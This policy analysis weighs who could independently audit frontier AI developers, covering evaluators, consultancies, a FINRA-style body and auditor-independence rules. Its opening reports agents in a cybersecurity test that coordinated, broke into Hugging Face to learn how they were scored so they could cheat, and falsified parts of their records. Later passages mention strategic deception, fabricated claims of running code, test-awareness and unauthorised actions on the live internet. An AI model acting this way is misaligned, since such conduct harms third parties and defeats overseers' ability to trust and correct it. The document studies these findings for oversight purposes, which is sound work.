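In July 2026 OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the work for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in all. They published on 26 August.

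The team took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire AAL-1 audit would cost. The team spoke to nine OpenAI researchers at some length and could ask for data, but could not search OpenAI's systems itself.

For the first two visits, OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts. After the team noted in a draft that its data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team then checked the new set by looking for the agent that had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It concluded that the agents in its data had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. The work was careful, but it depended on OpenAI agreeing to supply the larger set.

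METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how their test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had received tasks that nobody could complete, and the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of their own record. OpenAI used these findings in its own report.

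The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why, and OpenAI chose the dates it covered. The team could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach went, whether the company responded well or how training had produced the behaviour. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, but this was outside the investigation because it happened after the last date in scope.

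The team also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had joined the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule this out.

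OpenAI could redact confidential information, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators say they also knew that a serious finding might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made", although they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for saying so, but their admission shows that an evaluator can feel pressure over what it reports even when it takes no money from the developer.

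### Apollo Research and Transluce

Apollo Research, based in London, began in 2023 with a charity as its sponsor. It specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while deceiving the people in charge of it, and has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it strategically deceived people at a high rate, and advised Anthropic not to release it or even use it internally. Anthropic published this advice in its system card, the document a developer issues with a new model. The company judged that later training had largely fixed the problem and released the finished version.

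Apollo has also reached the limits of its methods. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it declined to give a formal assessment because the model's output so often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo thought the results would prove little without much more work. This was the right decision, because readers might have mistaken a weak pass for a real one, but Anthropic still released the model.

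Apollo now has better access. It will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The question about internal use may be the most valuable, because ordinary work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

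Transluce, a nonprofit founded in 2024, builds tools that use AI to search transcripts for behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. In April 2025 it reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code it could not run, and invented excuses when users challenged it. OpenAI has since chosen Transluce as one of its four embedded assessors, with Apollo, METR and Goodfire, so Transluce evidently did not lose access by publishing an embarrassing finding.

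### SecureBio, Irregular and the narrower specialists

SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is the natural candidate to judge the filters in the running example because it concentrates on biological risks. In 2025 it and its partners published a test of practical virology. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took the test, even though the experts answered questions from their own specialities. SecureBio's two-month review for Anthropic shows that it can also examine a developer's written argument in depth.

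Irregular, an Israeli company formerly called Pattern Labs, uses simulated computer networks to test whether models can carry out cyberattacks. It raised $80 million from investors in 2025 and has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The public mostly sees its results as summaries in the developers' system cards, so anyone considering it as a regulator should ask to read some of the original reports.

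Goodfire, also a company, studies a model's internal workings as well as its answers, which may eventually help evaluators test models that can tell when they are being tested. Its main audience at OpenAI will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, specialises in breaking safeguards and in 2025 published a method for defeating several layers of filters one at a time. Gray Swan, a company that sells security products for AI, runs contests in which members of the public attack models for prize money. In one 2025 contest, participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times. All three organisations look better suited to working under a lead auditor than to leading an audit themselves.

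### Two public yardsticks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI in the United States show what an evaluator can do with government backing. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that it had given AISI versions of its systems with some protections removed, and that AISI had sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI also reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together the flaws let an attacker take control about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

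A private candidate for checking the filters should be able to show results as specific as these, though this will be harder without a government's access to secret information or its standing.

Public bodies also make mistakes with dangerous tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, with the usual safeguards off, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's own four incidents all happened in tests that one outside partner had built and that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Anyone choosing a regulator should ask each candidate that runs such tests how it checks that a model cannot get out of the test environment.

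### The candidates compared

The table sets each candidate's record against the criteria.

| Candidate | Expertise | Deepest access | Capacity shown | Bad news made public | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR (nonprofit) | Autonomous agents and loss of control | Internal data and interviews at Anthropic over eleven weeks | About 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic; three investigators at OpenAI | Called Anthropic's evidence inadequate | Personal ties to developers |
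| Apollo Research (began under a charity) | Deception by models | Training records and unreleased models at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Advised against using an early Claude Opus 4 | No findings yet from its deeper access |
| Transluce (nonprofit) | Unexpected behaviour | Pre-release o3; now an embedded assessor at OpenAI | Tools that search many transcripts | Reported that o3 invented actions | Short record |
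| SecureBio (nonprofit) | Biological risks | 110 pages of extra material from Anthropic | Two months on one section of a report | Showed o3 outscoring virologists | Covers one kind of risk |
| Irregular (company) | Cyberattacks | Models before release | $80 million from investors | Mostly within developers' own documents | Developers are its customers |
| Goodfire (company) | Models' internal workings | Model internals at OpenAI | Researchers inside OpenAI | Nothing yet from its work at OpenAI | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |
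| FAR.AI (nonprofit) | Breaking safeguards | Safeguards before release | Small expert teams | Published a way through layered filters | Narrow remit |
| Gray Swan (company) | Attacks by large crowds | Models entered in its contests | 1.8 million attempts in one contest | More than 60,000 successful attacks | Sells security products |
| UK AISI (government) | Most severe risks | Systems with protections removed | More than 100 technical staff | Reported an accident in its own testing | Cannot block a release |
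| US CAISI (government) | Security and national security risks | Products and models from US developers | Can draw on other agencies | Found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Cannot block a release |

The private candidates seem similarly accountable. No official body can remove any of them from a register, so they would lose their reputation and perhaps their access if they made a bad assessment. They differ more in how widely people accept them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too closely tied to the top developers, and that METR has attracted particular criticism.

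### How much the records prove

Short tests can miss rare failures. If a tester makes *n* independent attempts and sees no failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Three hundred attempts without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below 1 percent, which is weak assurance for a model that answers millions of requests a day.

A model that recognises tests makes this worse. Suppose it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects 80 percent of them. Only 60 of the 300 attempts then show how it behaves in ordinary use, so the upper limit on its failure rate there rises from 1 percent to 5 percent. Nobody knows the true percentage of tests a model suspects, because it can suspect one without writing the suspicion down.

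Eric Syphard, who heads AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations leave out how often models create software vulnerabilities and how much their answers vary from prompt to prompt. Booz Allen sells evaluations itself, so it may have an interest in criticising others, but the complaint is easy to check against a candidate's past reports.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that most outside assessors saw only public products and documents. Developers that allowed more access could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, the best of which reached AAL-1.

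Limits on time and access have eased the most since then. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 but eleven weeks at Anthropic, and Apollo will have four months at OpenAI. METR is also due to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and will set its own priorities. Examining the run should help a little with models that recognise tests, because an assessor can look at what a model did when nobody was testing its honesty, though a model may suspect that a training task is a test too.

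Restrictions on publication have eased somewhat. Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's October review, but it could only redact the November ones, and METR could tell readers when a redaction mattered. Evaluation teams are still small, and they now cope with the volume of evidence by having AI, often the developer's own model, do much of the reading. This is a weakness that hardly existed when people read the transcripts themselves.

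The scope of the work has changed least. METR's eleven-week review came close to AAL-2 in length and in the amount of internal data, but it covered only one question about one company. The other reviews mostly covered a single section of a report or a single model, and the Hugging Face investigation left out the company's safeguards and its response. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how it makes decisions about safety. In the running example, finding out what the executive knew before approving the release means reading emails and minutes, and questioning managers who may not want to talk. The closest thing in these records is METR's fifteen or so interviews at Anthropic, which were about how fast the research was going.

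## Consultancies, assurance firms, industry bodies and other candidates

Assurance firms routinely read minutes and question reluctant managers. Two US firms, Schellman and A-LIGN, check whether technology companies follow security and privacy standards. They ask the company to show that it meets each requirement on a list, and they examine a sample of the records. In the running example, such a firm could check whether the promised two weeks of attacks took place by comparing the experts' timesheets with the computer logs.

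But timesheets can't show how well the experts attacked the filters. An assurance firm with no staff who can attack a model would have to trust that the experts were skilled. Such a firm is a good choice for checking whether a developer kept its word, but a poor one for judging whether the filters work.

Both firms would gain from stricter rules. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors and independent checks on the quality of their work, and Schellman already sells accredited assurance. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from A-LIGN, adds that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. This argument is self-interested but probably right. Suppose a careful audit takes 1,000 hours, a careless one takes 200, and the two certificates look the same. A developer that only wants the certificate will buy the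 cheaper audit, and the careful firm will have to lower its standards or leave the market. The risk is that the rules will treat accreditation alone as proof that an auditor is qualified, which would favour these firms over evaluators that know far more about models.

### Testing laboratories and certificates

UL Solutions tests products. Its predecessor began checking electrical equipment for fire risk in the 1890s, with support from insurers. A manufacturer submits a sample, and UL tests it against a published standard. If the sample passes, the manufacturer may print the UL mark on the product. UL then sends inspectors to the factory, often unannounced, to check that the products still match the sample. An AI regulator should make similar checks, since a developer could show an auditor one set of filters and give its customers another.

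The laboratory test is harder to copy because a model, unlike a toaster, might behave better in a laboratory. The engineers who write a toaster standard also know roughly how hot a toaster can get before it starts a fire, whereas there is no agreed limit on how much help a model may give someone making a biological weapon. UL would have to invent a standard before it could test models. It would also gain a large new market if governments or big customers began to require a mark for AI.

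The AICPA and AIUC scheme combines an accountants' examination with quarterly tests against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. This suits a business that wants to know whether a customer-service agent will leak its data. It protects poorly against a determined attacker, because a developer could change its filters the day after a test and the change could go untested for nearly three months.

AICPA's members would get more work from the scheme. AIUC wrote the standard, sells the certification and offers insurance for AI agents. The insurance gives it something to lose if it certifies a bad product, although no insurer could cover the cost of a pandemic.

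### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic has made the largest bet so far on a non-specialist. On 18 September 2026 it announced that Accenture, a consultancy with more than 700,000 employees, would put evaluators inside the company. They will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test its safeguards, and assess alignment, meaning whether the models pursue the goals Anthropic intends. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. They can also report incidents and check that the company keeps its safety commitments.

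Anthropic says only that it and Accenture "expect to invest" $1 billion or more each over five years, which is less firm than the commitment described in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026).

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. It was a British startup with about 400 staff and close ties to the UK government when Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Faculty has some experience with frontier models, and OpenAI credited it as one of the outside groups that tested its o1 model in 2024. Anthropic, however, says it chose Accenture because the company helps businesses and governments use AI and so knows what happens to models in practice. This knowledge should help evaluators find ordinary failures, such as an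 agent deleting a client's records, but it is less relevant to biological weapons or a model escaping human control.

Accenture also has much other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced the previous December that the two companies would form a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "our largest ever deployment" (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). The companies also planned to sell joint products to banks, healthcare companies and public bodies, which had been slow to adopt AI because of rules on compliance and data.

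Those are the clients most likely to be put off by a bad safety report. Suppose Faculty found that the filters in the running example didn't work. If Faculty published this, Accenture could lose sales of its own Claude products and annoy a business partner. Accenture would also have to explain to existing clients why it had installed the model.

The usual test of an auditor's independence, the share of its income that comes from one client, would miss this. If Anthropic paid its entire $1 billion to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, far below the 10 or 15 percent that raises concern in other professions. But $200 million a year would be $500,000 for each of the 400 people Faculty had in January, which could easily make Anthropic Faculty's most important client. Whoever is choosing should therefore apply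 the test to the team doing the work as well as the whole company, and should count what the auditor earns by selling the developer's products.

Faculty's position inside Accenture could cause a further conflict of interest. Under the January deal, Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, was to become Accenture's chief technology officer. If Warner still oversees Faculty, he may be responsible both for evaluating Claude and for deciding how much Accenture relies on it.

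According to Stanciuc, Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding to paying Accenture itself, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic deserves credit for being open about this, but better funding would solve only part of the problem, because Accenture would still be selling Claude even if a government paid all of Faculty's fee.

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the same day as the announcement. Accenture would clearly fail the Forum's rule against other significant business with developers. Two months later, OpenAI chose only specialists as its embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods.

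Accenture could still be useful because it can hire and train people on a scale that no specialist can match. Anthropic has since brought in METR too, so the public doesn't have to rely on Accenture alone. Accenture could reasonably supply staff and computing power to a lead auditor with no stake in Claude's sales. But while it has a business group built around Claude, it shouldn't be the lead auditor, and it certainly shouldn't have the power to approve a release.

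### Booz Allen

Booz Allen, which earns nearly all of its revenue from the US government, has many staff with security clearances. They could work with the secret information needed to judge whether a model's instructions would produce a working weapon. The firm's public record on frontier models is thin, so anyone considering the firm should ask to see its past evaluations. It also had a well-known security failure in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked National Security Agency documents while working for the firm.

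Booz Allen also has commercial ties to a developer. In June 2026 it formed a partnership with OpenAI to supply AI for national security work (Lyons-Burt, 2026, *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*). It would be an awkward judge of OpenAI for the same reason that Accenture is an awkward judge of Anthropic. Its reliance on government contracts is a separate worry, because it could lose business by disagreeing with officials who wanted to punish one developer or protect another.

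### RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology

Research and civil-liberties institutes have no AI products to sell. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations) suggests pairing two of them. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, has decades of experience with classified research. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) has expertise in civil and political rights. Together they could coordinate existing evaluators in governments, nonprofits and universities.

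The two are paired because a frontier regulator needs the trust of people who want different things. It will discover facts that are themselves national security secrets, and its access to every developer's unreleased models will make it a prime target for spies. But if it gets too close to the intelligence agencies, the public and allied governments may not trust it. They may also lose interest in a body that tests for weapons and ignores privacy and jobs.

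Nguyen and colleagues propose funding three tasks separately. Industry would not fund the work of defining "safe". Developers could pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. Developers would have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

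This is a better starting point for independence than the Accenture agreement, but neither institute is free of ties. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and left it in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's work. CDT has long accepted donations from technology companies, including Google and Meta. Both institutes would gain influence from the role, and RAND could also gain substantial paid research.

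Expertise is the bigger problem. Nguyen and colleagues concede that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. RAND has researchers who study AI and biological weapons, but CDT mostly works on policy. Neither could replace METR or SecureBio, but either could commission the tests, choose the testers and decide what to publish.

The two institutes might also disagree. If testers found a way through the filters, RAND might want to keep the method secret while CDT wanted to warn the public. Nguyen and colleagues propose a sensible compromise in which the public gets a rating, the developer gets a confidential report and the government gets the classified details. Someone would still have to decide which facts belonged in which version, and officials tend to classify too much when nobody stops them. Anyone who chooses this pairing should settle in advance which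 institute decides when they disagree.

### How FINRA works

All the candidates so far would need somebody else to give them power over a developer, but a self-regulatory organisation already has power over its members. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers.

Firms that sell securities to the US public must generally belong to FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms. Members fund it through fees based partly on their income and how many brokers they employ. FINRA drafts its own rules but must submit them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it. The SEC normally publishes a proposed rule for comment before deciding whether to approve it. Approved rules bind members with the force of law (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*).

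FINRA's staff examine the firms and investigate complaints. If they think a firm or a broker has broken a rule, they can settle the case or take it to a hearing panel, which usually includes two people from the industry. The panel can impose a fine, suspend or bar a broker, or expel a firm. The losing side can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

FINRA does punish its members. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, then its largest penalty, over failings that included misleading customers and system outages. It also publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, which lets outsiders study how well the system works. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used those records and found that about 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs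 after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year.

FINRA's worst failures involved large frauds by people with high standing. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined the brokerage firm of Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, without discovering the largest Ponzi scheme in history, partly because Madoff ran it through an advisory business outside FINRA's authority. FINRA's own 2009 review also found that its predecessor had missed a chance to stop another huge fraud, run by the financier Allen Stanford, despite receiving credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The SEC had wider powers but also failed to stop either fraud for years.

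This record should worry anyone who wants to copy FINRA for AI. FINRA does best with common offences that customers complain about. A dangerous frontier model may cause no harm until it hurts a great many people, and the evidence may be inside a respected company, in a system the regulator has no authority to inspect. An AI version would therefore need authority over models that developers use only internally, as Thomas proposes, and it couldn't wait for complaints.

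### The proposal for a frontier AI version

The idea gained support quickly in 2026. Thomas proposed a supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI in April, and Google published its own version in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA and told Axios that he wanted it working before the end of the year. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under that plan, the new body would report to the SEC.

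Google's plan appealed partly because the government's approach at the time was unpopular. The Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House had then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Under Google's plan, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later be required for releasing a model in the United States.

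As of early December, the United States had no such body. The administration had signed the accord, which keeps the voluntary part of the idea but almost nothing else. The table compares the accord with FINRA and with Thomas's design, which is more detailed than Google's.

| Feature | FINRA | Thomas's design for AI | The accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Firms that sell securities to the public must join | Compulsory for US developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ calculations; foreign developers obey the rules but have no vote | Six companies that volunteered |
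| Money | Fees from members | A levy on providers of computing power, who pass on the cost | Each company hires its own auditor or evaluator |
| Rules | FINRA drafts them and the SEC approves them | The body drafts them and a government supervisor approves them; the supervisor can write a rule if the body fails to | The companies meet to set standards |
| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from industry | Independent governors outnumber industry's by two or three | A committee of each company's own board |
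| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | Extra tests and stricter monitoring; the supervisor can suspend a model or impose large fines | None in law |

The small number of frontier developers makes FINRA hard to copy. FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 members and lose little income. If six developers paid equally for an AI body, expelling one would cost it a sixth of its income, and any two could threaten to cripple it by withholding their fees. Thomas's levy on computing power is a good answer, because the money would come from the whole AI economy. The body would need a lot of money. Thomas expects an expert AI engineer to cost roughly $1 million a year, so 200 engineers would cost about $200 million a year, before paying for computers.

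A levy wouldn't stop a few large companies from dominating the body in other ways. They would employ most of the people who understood the rules, and they could press for a membership threshold that suited them. Thomas would have the government set the threshold and would give independent governors a majority on the board. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such majorities can weaken over time, as governors meant to represent the public acquire interests of their own. Members' incentives can help enforcement, though, because their compliance costs differ and at least one developer will usually want the body to enforce a particular rule against the others.

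Political control is also a problem. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will answer to the party in power. Thomas relies on the private board for independence, since the president couldn't dismiss its members. But in the same design the supervisor approves the budget and the rules and can veto new governors, so a hostile administration could still do a lot of damage.

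The SEC would also be an odd supervisor. It knows how to oversee a body like FINRA but lacks the experts and the facilities for classified work needed to judge tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Thomas would rather build a supervisor out of CAISI, which already has some of the expertise.

Self-regulation may also be slower than hoped, though speed is one of the main arguments for it. The US constitution limits how far the government can hand its powers to a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If courts treated an order to delay a model's release in the same way, the developer in the running example might release the model while the government was still reviewing the order. The law that creates the body should therefore specify who can impose an emergency delay, and for how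 long.

A full version needs that law, because only Congress can make membership compulsory. Thomas suggests the president could start sooner by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would shield developers from antitrust claims. The developers could draft testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could buy AI only from companies that followed them. The accord's regular meetings could grow into something like this. For now, anyone appointing a checker can't appoint a FINRA for AI, and shouldn't treat the accord as a substitute for one.

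### Rival developers as reviewers

Developers could also review each other's models. They have the best expertise and computing power, and a reason to look hard for a competitor's mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's public models with some safeguards relaxed and published the results. Both reviews produced useful criticism. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

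The nuclear industry has a longer-running precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect plants. The companies cooperate because an accident at one plant could close all the others. They also rarely compete for the same customers, whereas AI developers compete for customers, staff and investors.

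That competition could bias reviews in either direction. A reviewer might exaggerate a rival's faults to delay its product, or go easy on the rival in the hope of the same treatment when its own model is reviewed. With so few developers, every reviewer would soon be reviewing a company that had reviewed it. Close cooperation also raises antitrust problems, and a developer would be reckless to show an unreleased model's design to its main competitor.

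Developers could get most of the benefit without those risks by giving their best attacks to a neutral evaluator, which would run them on everyone's models and publish the results. In the running example, the evaluator could test the new model with every trick that had beaten the other companies' filters. Rivals would not need to see the model and would have no say in whether it passed.

### One trusted engineer

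A government in a hurry might prefer to appoint one widely respected engineer. One person can start work almost immediately, the public can recognise a name more easily than an institution, and an eminent engineer who doesn't need another job could be hard to intimidate.

The work is far too large for one person. METR's eleven-week review at Anthropic answered a single question and would have taken one person about 27 weeks. At that rate, one engineer would need more than three years to answer the same question at six companies, and the models would be long out of date by then. The job also requires knowledge of biology, computer security and corporate records, and nobody has all three.

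Assistants would solve the problem of time, but the engineer would then be signing conclusions that rested mostly on the assistants' work. The public would be trusting people it hadn't heard of because it recognized the engineer's name. A developer that wanted a lenient decision would also need to influence only one person, perhaps only through friendship or flattery.

Eminence may also be the wrong qualification for a governor. Hassabis would like winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, among the governors of a standards body. Thomas answers that governors need judgement, political skill and experience of challenging powerful people, and compares the ideal governor to an activist investor. Thomas is right, because staff can explain the technical details, but governors must be able to tell a chief executive that a release will be delayed. A respected engineer who could do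 that might make a very good chair, if the rest of the board could outvote them.

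## Checking a candidate's independence

A developer can influence the whole organisation that checks it through money, friendship or flattery, even without meaning to. People choosing a checker can't see this influence directly. US financial auditing has the same problem, so it mostly restricts ties that outsiders can see. The SEC's independence rule disqualifies an auditor who is not impartial, and also one whom a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would judge incapable of impartiality. Under the second test, nobody has to prove that a tie changed a finding.

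### Enron and the rules that followed

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron was hiding debts and losses in partnerships that its finance chief ran, and Andersen approved the accounts. When this became public in late 2001, Enron went bankrupt, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

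Enron's $52 million was only about 0.6 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a test based on the whole firm's income would not have identified a problem. The money mattered far more to the partners in Houston who did the work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. Their notes describe Enron as aggressive in structuring its deals and mention that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and the partners decided to keep it. An Andersen accounting specialist had found at least part of the problem and objected to Enron's methods, but the firm overruled the specialist. A few weeks after the partners' discussion, Enron complained about the specialist, and Andersen took the specialist off Enron's work.

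Andersen had ties to Enron beyond its fees. Its staff had permanent offices in Enron's building and did much of Enron's internal auditing, so Andersen was partly checking its own work. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had come from Andersen.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the SEC wrote the new limits into its rule. An auditor may no longer keep a public client's books, design its financial software, do its internal auditing or act as its management, and the client's audit committee must approve any other service in advance. The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must leave the audit after five years and stay off it for another five. A firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that audit for the firm in the previous year. Older parts of the rule forbid the audit team, its managers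 and their spouses to own any shares in the client. They also forbid close relatives to hold senior finance posts at the client or sit on its board, and they forbid most business with the client beyond ordinary purchases.

Two of these limits would not have applied at Enron: the rotation rule, because Andersen's lead partner had held the job only since 1997, and the one-year wait, because Causey had left the firm in 1991. The ban on consulting and internal auditing would have applied, but the evidence that consulting fees corrupt auditors in general is mixed. A 2002 study of financially distressed companies by DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no sign that auditors with larger consulting fees were less willing to warn that a client might fail. The accountants' rules are a sensible minimum for AI, but meeting them doesn't show that a candidate is independent.

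### A procedure for nine ties

The chooser should put the same written questions to the candidate, to each member of the proposed team and to anyone who sets their pay or can change the report. The answers should cover spouses and at least the past two years. The chooser should then ask the developer for its own list of payments, credits, contracts and former staff, and compare that list with the answers. A candidate may forget a small contract, but several omissions that all make it look more independent are a reason to reject it.

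The table adapts the accountants' limits to AI and adds tests for ties that those limits don't cover.

| Tie | Ask for | What disqualifies | What disclosure or recusal can cure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | Shares, options and loans, including those of spouses | Any holding by the candidate, the team or its managers | Holdings of staff who have no influence on the work |
| Fees | Income from each developer, for the organisation and for the team | A fee that depends on the result | A share above 10 percent, with disclosure; above 15 percent, somebody else should pay |
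| Other business | Contracts, resale deals and joint ventures | Selling the developer's products, or checking a system the candidate helped build | Ordinary purchases at public prices |
| Free computing or model credits | Their value at list price, and every use of them | Credits that the developer can withdraw after a bad finding | Credits for testing the supplier's own models |
| Shared funders | Dated amounts, the original source of any grant that passed through another body, and each donor's stake in a developer | A donor with a large stake who could close the candidate by leaving, or who influences findings | Smaller gifts without conditions |
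| Past and future jobs | Work histories and current job talks | Judging one's own past work, or negotiating for a job during the assessment | Earlier employment, after at least a year's wait |
| Family and friendship | Partners, close relatives, housemates and close friends at the developer | A partner or close relative in a senior or safety post there | One person's tie, if that person neither does nor manages the work |
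| Shared beliefs | Public positions, and a written forecast of which results would change the conclusion | Refusal to name any such result | Differing outlooks, if a second evaluator with another view sees the evidence |
| Dependence on access | Who can end the access, and on what grounds | Power to end it because of a finding | Very little; the contract has to deal with it |

The SEC sets no fixed limit on the share of income from one client, so the 10 and 15 percent figures come from British and international accounting codes. As with Accenture, these figures should apply to the team as well as the firm.

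Recusal works when only one person has a tie and others can do the job, but not when the whole organisation has the tie or the person who steps aside still decides the team's promotions. Disclosure is a weaker safeguard than it looks. In a 2005 experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that advisers who had to disclose a conflict gave more biased advice than advisers who did not disclose it, and that the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

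The chooser should also ask which way each tie would bias a finding. Shares, fees and joint business favour the developer, and family, friendship and dependence on access mostly do too. A funder's shares favour the developer it part-owns and may work against that developer's rivals. Former employees might protect their friends or act on a grudge, and an evaluator who wants a job might soften a report or try to impress with a clever attack. Fear of AI would bias findings against the developer, and donors who share that fear may prefer to fund alarming results.

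A reader can use the direction of an evaluator's bias to judge how far to trust a particular result. If an evaluator with reasons to be lenient reports that the filters in the running example don't work, the report is more convincing because it came from that evaluator. If the same evaluator reports that the filters are sound, the reader should want a second opinion.

### METR under the procedure

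METR is a good practice case because it discloses a lot about itself and has had thorough critics. It does well on financial independence from developers, since it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, writes that it has not accepted payment from developers for running evaluations either. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says instead that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work. Someone considering METR would still want signed statements about shares that its staff and their spouses own. They would also want to ask whether the bar on donations covers former employees and outside investors, who may own far more of a developer than its current staff do.

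METR does not sell products with any developer, but it runs some risk of checking its own work. It prototyped the approach of tying a developer's safeguards to measured capabilities, which many developers' safety policies now build on. When METR judges whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in such a policy, it is partly judging a method it promoted. METR's *Updates* also list two exercises in 2026 in which METR staff spent three weeks attacking a developer's internal monitoring, at Anthropic in March and, with a Redwood Research employee, at OpenAI in October. They found new weaknesses both times. This work is valuable, but anyone who suggests a repair should let a colleague judge whether it worked.

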